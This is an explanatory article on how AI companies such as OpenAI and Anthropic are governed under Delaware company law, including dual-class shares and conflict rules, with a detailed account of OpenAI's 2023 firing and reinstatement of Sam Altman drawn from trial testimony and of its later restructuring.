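# Corporate governance and accountability at AI companies: who controls the leaders, what they own and who can challenge them

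## Who can direct, remove or sue the leaders of an AI company

Corporate governance is the set of rules and habits that divide power over a company among its owners, the directors who oversee it and the executives who run it. It has drawn unusual attention at the companies building the most capable AI systems, partly because a few executives hold so much power and partly because the legal structures are odd. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A trust elects most of the board of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, each hold enough votes to outvote all other shareholders combined.

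All of this sits on top of ordinary company law, which in the United States is mostly state law. Delaware's matters most here, because OpenAI and Anthropic both incorporated there, as have a great many large American companies. (SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024.)

### What a board can do, and what shareholders can do to a board

A board of directors is the small group of people legally responsible for overseeing a company. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs the people who do, unless the company's charter gives that job to somebody else. This power includes hiring and firing the chief executive. A majority of the directors must be present for a vote, and a majority of those present decides it, unless the charter or bylaws require more. On a board of seven, four directors can therefore meet and three of them can dismiss the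 chief executive. The board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing.

*Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, describes it as a basic principle of Delaware law that directors manage the company even though the money at risk belongs to the shareholders. Shareholders ordinarily cannot order a board to withdraw a product or fire an executive, but holders of a majority of the votes can remove any director, with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, however, so that only some seats come up for election each year, shareholders normally need cause. And if the charter lets one class of shares elect particular directors, only that class can remove them without cause. This rule lets a charter give a trust or a founder lasting control over part of a board.

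Shareholders of listed companies can also put proposals to a shareholder vote, though the results are usually advisory. Federal Rule 14a-8 sets out when a company must include these proposals in the materials it sends out before a vote. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share markets, proposed to abolish the rule. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) would leave the matter to state law and each company's own documents.

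### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty for the organisation and not for private gain. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide to its company law, explains that the duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the facts that matter to a decision and critically review what managers give them. Under the duty of loyalty, a director may not use the post for personal advantage, push the company into an unfair deal in which the director has an interest, or have the company break the law because doing so is profitable.

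Courts enforce directors' duty of care only weakly. Judges step in only for gross negligence, where directors departed drastically from what a careful person would have done. A company's charter can also free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones. And the law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers. That protection is sensible, but it complicates oversight because the board is supposed to be watching the same officers who write the reports.

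Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess directors' decisions, even those that turn out badly, if most of the directors have no conflicting interest and they act in good faith and with due care. The argument for the rule is that shareholders want companies to take risks, and directors who expected a lawsuit after every failure would take fewer.

A judge will normally defer to an AI company's board on when to release a model, how much to spend on safety research, whether to retire a product and who should be chief executive. Somebody who wants a court to look harder has to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or barely tried to find out the facts, not just that they were foolish.

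Directors can also breach their duties by failing to act. In 1996 Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's business court, considered what the board of Caremark, a health care company, should have done about lawbreaking by its employees. Under the Caremark duty, which developed from that case and later ones, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious legal and safety problems to their attention, and they must not knowingly ignore the warnings they receive. Because courts treat a breach as disloyalty, a company's charter cannot exempt directors from paying damages. But a shareholder has to prove bad faith, and most of these suits fail early.

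One suit that survived early dismissal concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose listeria-contaminated products killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had no committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, probably the most important risk for an ice cream maker.

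It is unsettled how far this duty covers the risks of AI. The State of Delaware guide describes it in terms of the laws that apply to a company's operations, such as environmental, labor and criminal law. Ice cream makers work under food safety rules, but where no law requires a particular test of an AI model, a shareholder has less to cite against the board. Directors would probably be exposed to a successful claim if they had no channel for hearing about dangerous model behaviour, but probably not if their safety committee met, read the reports and then made a bad decision.

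### Whom directors serve and who can enforce it

A nonprofit's directors serve the purpose in its charter. It has no owners, so no shareholder can sue them for neglecting that purpose. Enforcement is mainly the responsibility of the state attorney general, who can decide whether to act. Donors, users and the people a charity is meant to help usually lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court.

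In an ordinary corporation, directors serve the company and its stockholders, and a stockholder can bring a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. Any money recovered generally goes to the company. According to Open Casebook, an online law textbook, Delaware sets no minimum holding for such a suit at an ordinary corporation, so one share can be enough. The harder requirement is that the stockholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be pointless because too many directors are compromised.

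Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Later sections of the statute remove most of this requirement's force. Directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or the effect of the company's conduct on them. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duty if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. This test is close to the business judgment rule, applied to a wider set of goals.

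Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and the plaintiffs must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At a private company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion, which in practice only the founders and a handful of the largest investors hold. Once that company lists, the threshold falls to $2 million, which a small pension fund or a few hundred individuals pooling their shares could meet. Courts would still judge the directors by the same lenient test.

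A chatbot user, a family living beside a data centre or a citizen worried about catastrophe can bring this claim only if they are also shareholders above the threshold. Users can sue over their own injuries under consumer or product liability law, but those cases concern the harm, and the court does not have to decide how the board weighed profit against mission. The public also has no right to the relevant information. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, against objectives and standards that the board has chosen. It has to publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require that.

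The corporate form therefore mostly permits a board to give up profit for the sake of safety. A board that does so has a good answer for an angry investor, but the form gives nobody outside the company a way to make the board do it.

### Dual-class shares and what the returns show

The legal form matters less when one person controls the vote. Dual-class stock lets outsiders buy into a company while most of the voting power stays with a few people, usually its founders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Fortune).

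Suppose a company has 100 million shares. The founder holds 10 million Class B shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 90 million Class A shares with one vote each. The founder casts 100 million of 190 million votes, or 52.6%, while owning 10% of the company. At ten votes a share, a founder needs just over one-eleventh of the shares, about 9.1%, to keep a majority. Issuing new shares can still end that majority. If the company sells another 20 million Class A shares to pay for computing, the founder falls to 100 million of 210 million votes, or 47.6%. Some charters prevent this. Anthropic's founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however many other shares exist.

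A chief executive with a majority of the votes can replace the board before it uses its power to dismiss them. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange let a controlled company, in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, operate without a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees on pay and nominations. It still needs an independent audit committee. Under Delaware law, a person with only a third of the votes can count as a controlling stockholder if they also have managerial authority and the two together give them power equivalent to holding a majority.

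These structures used to be rare in technology. Lichtenberg reported figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all listings the share was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. In the three years after listing, dual-class technology companies that went public since 1980 returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks, while single-class ones returned 2.4 points less.

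The companies' good prospects may explain both the share structure and the returns, so the gap doesn't show that founders do better when nobody can remove them. Investors accept weak votes most readily from the companies they most want to own, so a founder who can insist on ten votes a share probably had a stronger company to begin with.

The two groups also went public in different periods. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) shows that half of the 324 dual-class technology listings date from 2015 or later, compared with under 8% of single-class technology listings. Nearly a fifth of the single-class listings date from 1999 and 2000, around the peak of the dot-com bubble. Ritter's comparison with similar stocks over the same dates removes part of this problem, but it matches firms on size and the ratio of book value to market price, not industry. A crash that hit technology hardest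 would therefore still lower the single-class average.

If founder control itself produced good returns, dual-class companies outside technology should also have done better than single-class ones. On the same measure, the dual-class companies trailed comparable stocks by 12.1 points and the single-class companies trailed them by 13.8, a small difference. Ritter counts any firm with two or more share classes as dual-class, whoever holds the votes, so the category is only a rough stand-in for founder control. Share returns over three years are also a poor measure of whether anyone can hold a founder to account.

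### Conflicts of interest

An executive who owns part of a supplier, or who runs a second company that does business with the first, has an interest on both sides of a deal. Company law does not forbid this. Normally the executive discloses the interest and withdraws from the decision (recusal), leaving it to directors who have no stake in the outcome.

The Delaware Code rewards companies for doing most of this. A director or officer is safe from damages and court orders over the conflict if any one of these conditions holds:

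- the board or a committee knows the material facts, and a majority of its disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence;
- a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders, properly informed and free of coercion, go in favour;
- the deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

A disinterested director is not a party to the deal and has no material interest in it, nor a material relationship with anyone who does. If most of the board fails that test, a committee of at least two disinterested directors has to approve or recommend the deal. A conflicted director does not have to withdraw, and may help negotiate, sit in the meeting, count towards the quorum and vote, provided the other directors know of the involvement and enough disinterested directors agree. Whether executives leave the room therefore depends largely on company policy.

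Delaware courts used to examine major deals with a controlling shareholder for fairness even when the company had used independent decision-makers, and the State of Delaware's guide still describes that position. The state's legislature changed this in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21. The law firm Fenwick's *Open for Business* traces the change to the litigation over Musk's pay award at Tesla and to fears that companies would leave the state. Most such deals are now protected if they are approved by either an informed committee of disinterested directors, with power to negotiate and to refuse, or a vote of the disinterested shareholders. A transaction that takes a company private needs both approvals, unless it is fair. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the changes, including their application to past deals, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* on February 27, 2026 (Cooley, *Delaware Supreme Court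 Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments*, 2026).

This significantly loosens the rules for founder-controlled companies. Being nominated or elected by the founder is not in itself evidence that a director is biased. At a listed company, a director who meets the exchange's tests of independence from the company and from the founder is strongly presumed to be disinterested. A founder can therefore elect the board, and a committee of two directors can approve the founder's deal. A shareholder who objects has to challenge the committee's honesty, its information or its independence.

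Listed companies must at least tell investors about such deals. The federal rule, Item 404 (*Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations), requires a company to describe any transaction above $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest. Related persons are directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and their immediate families. The company must give the person's name, the nature of the interest, and the dollar value of both the deal and the person's share of it. It must also describe its procedure for approving such deals and identify any that did not go through it. An ordinary annual disclosure covers deals since the start of the last fiscal year. A prospectus, the document in which a company offers shares to the public, must also cover the two years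 before that.

Under Item 404, an interest does not count if it comes only from owning less than 10% of the other company, adding together the holdings of all related persons. Suppose an AI company's chief executive owns 9% of a chip supplier worth $20 billion. That stake is worth $1.8 billion, yet the AI company could buy from the supplier for years without reporting the connection under Item 404. This exemption would still apply if the chief executive sat on the supplier's board, but not if they also worked as one of its executives. Private companies that do not file these reports with the SEC do not have to make the disclosure at all.

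The SEC is reconsidering parts of this system. Its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, is mainly about pay but would also amend Item 404. Existing requirements stay in force for now, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). Another proposal, covered in Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Filer Status Changes With Significant Executive Compensation Disclosure Implications*, would let newly listed companies of any size give less detail on executive pay for at least five years.

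### Who can do what

Company law gives employees and the public almost no power over a company's leaders. Their influence comes from the company's need for staff, customers and the goodwill of politicians.

| Who | What they can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Appoint and dismiss the chief executive; approve or refuse conflicted deals | Depends on executives for information; whoever elects the directors can usually replace them |
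| Shareholders | Elect and remove directors; bring derivative suits; sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty if they hold enough shares | Cannot give executives orders; a founder with a majority outvotes the rest |
| Attorneys general | Enforce a nonprofit's charitable purpose; sue companies that break state consumer law | May choose not to act; no general say over business decisions |
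| Securities regulators | Enforce disclosure rules; sue over misleading statements; ask a court to bar someone from leading a listed company | Less reach over private companies; police what investors learn, not whether a product is safe |
| Courts | Award damages; block or undo deals | Need a plaintiff with standing; defer to disinterested directors |
| Employees | Resign, protest or report suspected lawbreaking; vote any shares they own | No formal power over leaders by virtue of the job |
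| Public | Boycott, campaign and lobby; sue over their own injuries | Cannot enforce directors' duties or the company's mission |

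## OpenAI's board dismisses and reinstates Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him had agreed to leave the board. The pressure to bring him back came from OpenAI's staff and from Microsoft, its largest investor, neither of which had a vote on the board. The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had no shareholders who could overrule the directors.

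The directors explained very little at the time. Much of the detail comes from sworn testimony and exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure. The case went to trial in spring 2026 and ended with the judge dismissing Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

### How four directors reached the decision

The board had six members that month. Altman, president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders who held no OpenAI equity: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If all six voted, a majority required four votes, so the outsiders needed at least one insider to vote with them.

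Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In his October 2025 testimony, recorded in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said removal had not been feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of the remaining board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He had also discussed the idea "for a long time" with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

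In a September 2022 document that she apparently gave to Altman, Murati also complained that constant panic and changing priorities were producing "chaos and churn", and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. Hayden Field of The Verge described the document, a trial exhibit, in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Murati took her worries about Altman's leadership to the board in the weeks before the dismissal, as the New York Times reporter Mike Isaac (2024) disclosed the following March.

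Sutskever meanwhile talked to Toner and then to the other two outsiders. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo as a disappearing email to the three outsiders only, because he believed if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear." He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

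The memo was a weak basis for dismissing a chief executive. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo also contained an allegation that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another colleague, and he did not check it. He suggested several people for the board to talk to but never spoke to them about the memo himself. When asked why, he said that it didn't occur to him. He also recalled no discussion among the directors about speaking to them. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had learned no facts that changed his view.

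The outside directors did not rely on the memo alone. Toner testified that the board already had concerns and that Sutskever's and Murati's added materially to them. On November 16 all four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive.

### From Friday to Tuesday

China Entrepreneur's *How Did the CEO Dismissed for "Lack of Trust" Return to the Board?* (2026, in Chinese) retells an account of the firing from Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula 1 race, when he joined a video call. Sutskever told him that he was fired, and Altman asked how he could help.

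In its public announcement, *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, OpenAI (2023) said that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the board's work. It gave no example. OpenAI also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay at the company and report to the new chief executive. Brockman quit the same day. By that evening The Information had reported three more departures, including director of research Jakub Pachocki's (SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023)).

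Microsoft had no warning of Altman's dismissal. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that a director should have contacted the company first and that he could not get clear answers afterwards about the board's reasons. He called the episode "amateur city", Courthouse News reported.

Altman later said that the directors asked him almost immediately to come back (Quartz). Over the weekend they also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. On a call with the board, Anthropic's leaders were enthusiastic but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. Two years later he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, and Toner as the most supportive.

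The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would betray its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. That isn't an absurd reading of a nonprofit's duties, because OpenAI's stated purpose was that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most work, should benefit humanity, and the company was a means to that end. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with Toner, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

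On Sunday evening Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on an arrangement, but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. As interim chief executive, Murati had already rehired Altman, and she told him that D'Angelo knew. When Altman asked her at around half past two on Monday morning how things stood, she answered "Directionally very bad." The board had chosen another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who used to run the video streaming site Twitch. In a statement that Sunday the directors stood by the dismissal and wrote that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They again gave no example. Altman, who thought the directors had been asking him back all weekend, later called Shear's appointment "real deception".

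On Monday, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and Nadella offered jobs to all OpenAI employees. The staff sent the board a letter threatening to resign and join the two men at Microsoft unless the directors stepped down and Altman returned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to ifeng Tech's *OpenAI's Former CTO Recalls Altman's Dismissal* (2026, in Chinese), and Field put the number above 750. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed. Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign."

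The board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman on November 21, and Altman formally returned on November 29. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The technology executive Bret Taylor joined as chair, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined as a director. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. In a message to staff, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review of what had happened.

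At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and giving Nadella a say over the new one (California Insider). Altman got most of this, but one director who had voted to dismiss him kept a seat. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

### The directors' reasons and Altman's answers

Toner first publicly explained the dismissal in December 2023, when she told the Wall Street Journal that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI and "make it more able to achieve its mission" (Fortune (2023)). In more specific testimony in 2026, she said the dismissal had no single cause but followed "a pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune (2026)).

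McCauley explained that the nonprofit's directors were supposed to oversee the for-profit company beneath them and relied mainly on management for information. She testified that they no longer trusted that information enough to base decisions on it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. This was a serious reason to dismiss Altman even without a proven lie, because directors can hardly rely in good faith on reports they have stopped believing.

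Some of the allegations are much better supported than others. The best supported is that Altman did not tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, and that she wasn't surprised because she was used to the board not being well informed. McCauley gave a similar account. So did Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, who said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, in The Verge's running coverage of the trial). Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children and testified for his side, but Toner and McCauley have no such tie. However, they describe a failure to inform the board, not a false statement to it.

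Murati made the most direct accusation of falsehood. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Sutskever's memo appears to cover the same episode, which involved the model GPT-4 Turbo and the OpenAI lawyer Jason Kwon. Sutskever admitted that he had never asked Kwon about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Murati's evidence is better than Sutskever's because she heard Altman's statement herself, but Kwon would be the best witness to what the lawyers had advised.

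In October 2023 Toner published a paper that included some implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Altman wanted Toner off the board, and McCauley testified that he then misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted her removed. Sutskever thought the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave and at one point supported her leaving, but a few weeks later he joined her in dismissing Altman.

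Other claims rely more on reporting. According to Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one (*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*). The directors also knew little about Altman's personal investments, a concern that the House Oversight Committee (2026) repeated from press reports. TechCrunch listed among the warning signs a test in India in which Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified that this model posed no great danger, but she objected to the precedent.

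Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying and insisted that the problem was miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice). When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

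None of the witnesses was neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Murati now runs a rival AI company. Sutskever has a rival company too, but he also had financial reasons to side with OpenAI. He still held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion when he testified at the trial, and he had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His criticism of Altman therefore deserves somewhat more weight, at least where he described things he saw himself.

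Taken together, the testimony makes it likely that Altman repeatedly left directors and colleagues with incomplete or wrong information. It is much weaker evidence about whether he meant to. His intent matters a great deal for judging him, but less for judging the board, because it could not supervise the company with bad information, whatever the reason for it.

### The WilmerHale review

On December 8, 2023, a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and OpenAI executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They considered the complaints that had reached the old board and others they found themselves.

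OpenAI's *Review completed*, published in March 2024, summarized WilmerHale's findings in a few paragraphs. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The directors believed that removing him would ease the company's management problems and did not foresee the upheaval that followed. They also acted in a hurry, without warning important parties, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

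Sutskever's testimony fits this criticism. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The criticism is harder to reconcile with another finding in the same summary, that the November 17 announcement accurately described the board's decision and its reasons. The board had claimed in that announcement that it followed a "deliberative review process".

The most important omission is a finding on whether Altman misled the directors. The statement that his conduct did not mandate removal leaves this open, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when it doesn't have to. Altman's supporters could read the statement as clearing him, and the old directors could reply that they had been free to remove him anyway.

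The statement about product safety is also narrower than it sounds. Several of the complaints were about whether a model had gone through a safety review and what Altman had told people about it. A director could think each model harmless and still object to wrong information about how the company had checked it. Murati's evidence supports WilmerHale's statement, because she described her concerns about Altman as "completely management related."

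OpenAI did not release the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders could not see which incidents the lawyers had examined, what witnesses had told them or how they had weighed conflicting accounts. Sutskever described his memo under oath about nineteen months later, and only because Musk had sued. Zilis testified that what troubled her most about the aftermath was that, in her view, OpenAI had not told the public what really happened. Her ties to Musk are a reason for caution about her motives, but anyone can check the basic complaint by reading the summary.

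OpenAI had ordinary reasons to keep some of the material private. Employees may speak more freely to investigators who will not publish their words, and a company facing lawsuits is reluctant to give its opponents a written account of its failings. OpenAI could still have listed the main allegations and said which ones the lawyers had confirmed.

The committee was also in an awkward position, because Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had to leave would have reopened the crisis. That doesn't show they were biased, and Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he also said he was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity. It is more telling that D'Angelo, who had signed the dismissal in November, was one of the three directors who declared in March, after seeing the findings,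 that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders.

Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of Instacart. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created new board committees. These measures addressed some of the old directors' complaints about information, since a hotline, for example, lets employees report problems without going through the chief executive. Murati testified that she still had problems with Altman after his return because he continued to avoid controversial decisions and tell people what they wanted to hear.

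### Why the dismissal did not hold

The board never lost its legal power to keep Altman out. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the three outsiders were a majority of the four remaining directors, and no shareholder could replace them. They could have kept Shear in charge, though OpenAI might have been left with fewer than a hundred people.

People have explained the reversal by the board's vague justification for the firing, the employees' financial interests, OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's money and computers, and real support for Altman among staff. All four probably contributed, but all four were already present on Sunday night, when the directors were still holding firm and had just appointed Shear. By the time the directors gave in two days later, Microsoft had offered every employee a job, nearly the whole staff had threatened to accept, and Sutskever had joined them.

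This makes Microsoft's offer look decisive, even though Microsoft could not give the board orders. It had invested $13 billion over the years and supplied the computing capacity on which OpenAI built its models (The Mendocino Voice), but it had no director, and its displeasure over the weekend had not been enough to bring Altman back. The offer made the employees' threat believable because it gave them somewhere to go together, with the same leaders and plenty of computing power. According to Zilis, Nadella described Microsoft at the time as "below them, above them, around them", which she called "terrifying".

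Money plausibly played a role, but how much is hard to measure. The dismissal coincided with a tender offer, in which investors offer to buy shares from a private company's employees, who otherwise have few chances to sell them. Employees had good reason to fear losing the sale if the company collapsed. But carrying out their own threat would also have wrecked the value of their shares, so the letter makes financial sense mainly as a bluff, or as a bet that the board would back down first. The explanation fits Sutskever poorly, because he had a very large stake, voted to dismiss Altman anyway, and testified that on the Saturday after the firing he was not worried about losing his equity.

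Loyalty to Altman best explains the earliest reactions. Brockman and the researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and hundreds of employees posted hearts and messages of support over the weekend. But a signature on Monday's letter is weak evidence that the signer approved of Altman. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, not because he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty. Murati's reason was similar. She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and said in June 2026 that it probably would have if she had not acted quickly. If two of Altman's sharpest internal critics signed to save the company, many others may have too.

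A better explanation might not have saved the decision. It might have moved some of the staff, who were choosing between a leader they knew and directors whose reasons they had not heard. In their letter, they objected to the board's process, which Murati said could not be trusted. But Murati knew the reasons better than almost anyone. She had supplied much of the evidence, and she still wanted Altman back after the directors went through their case with her again on Sunday night. The directors also could not easily have published their examples without exposing her and Sutskever as the sources.

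The board had no senior executive willing to defend its decision to the staff. Toner testified that Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, while the board was counting on Murati to legitimize it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati has rejected the suggestion that she was drifting, and said in 2026 that she had known at every moment what she needed to do.

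The directors had also misjudged the employees. Hagey reported that Sutskever expected them to cheer, but Sutskever testified that he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. Directors who expected indifference had little reason to prepare for a revolt, and they could hardly have prepared without revealing their plans. The outside directors and Sutskever kept their discussions from Altman because they thought he would stop them. For the same reason, they could not sound out Microsoft or the other executives, or ask the people named in the memo whether it was accurate.

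## OpenAI's restructuring and Elon Musk's lawsuit

After Altman's return, OpenAI began replacing the legal structure that had allowed four directors to dismiss him. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, and in October 2025 they let a revised plan go ahead on twenty conditions. Meanwhile, Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and donated to it, sued to reverse its shift to a for-profit structure. His case failed because he had filed it too late.

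### From a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) made it a non-stock corporation, so nobody could own shares in it. OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, not to advance "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain, the campaign against the restructuring run by lawyers and AI policy advocates, took its name from that phrase. The campaign's *An Open Letter* argued that building AGI was only a possible means to the mission and was never the mission itself.

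In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to fund larger-scale research and wider deployment. Investors and employees could profit from it up to a cap, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. For example, an investor who put in $10 million under a cap of ten times would keep the first $100 million of returns, and the nonprofit would get the rest. The nonprofit's ordinary stake was tiny, but its claim on returns above the cap would have been worth a great deal if AI proved as valuable as OpenAI hoped. The nonprofit also managed the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit.

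In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would spend its money on causes such as health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October and was working with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then OpenAI had already announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

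The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to prompting by the two attorneys general. Their offices may be slightly overstating their influence, since Musk's lawsuit and the petitioners were pushing in the same direction. But both offices supervise charities, and a formal objection from either could have delayed the deal in court.

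Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compared the old structure, the abandoned proposal and the final result. The main differences were these:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the for-profit company | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the for-profit board; can block releases on safety grounds |
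| Mission against profit | Mission came first | At most, directors would balance the two | Mission comes first on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion by press reports, or 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares later |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right |

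### Who owns OpenAI and who appoints its directors

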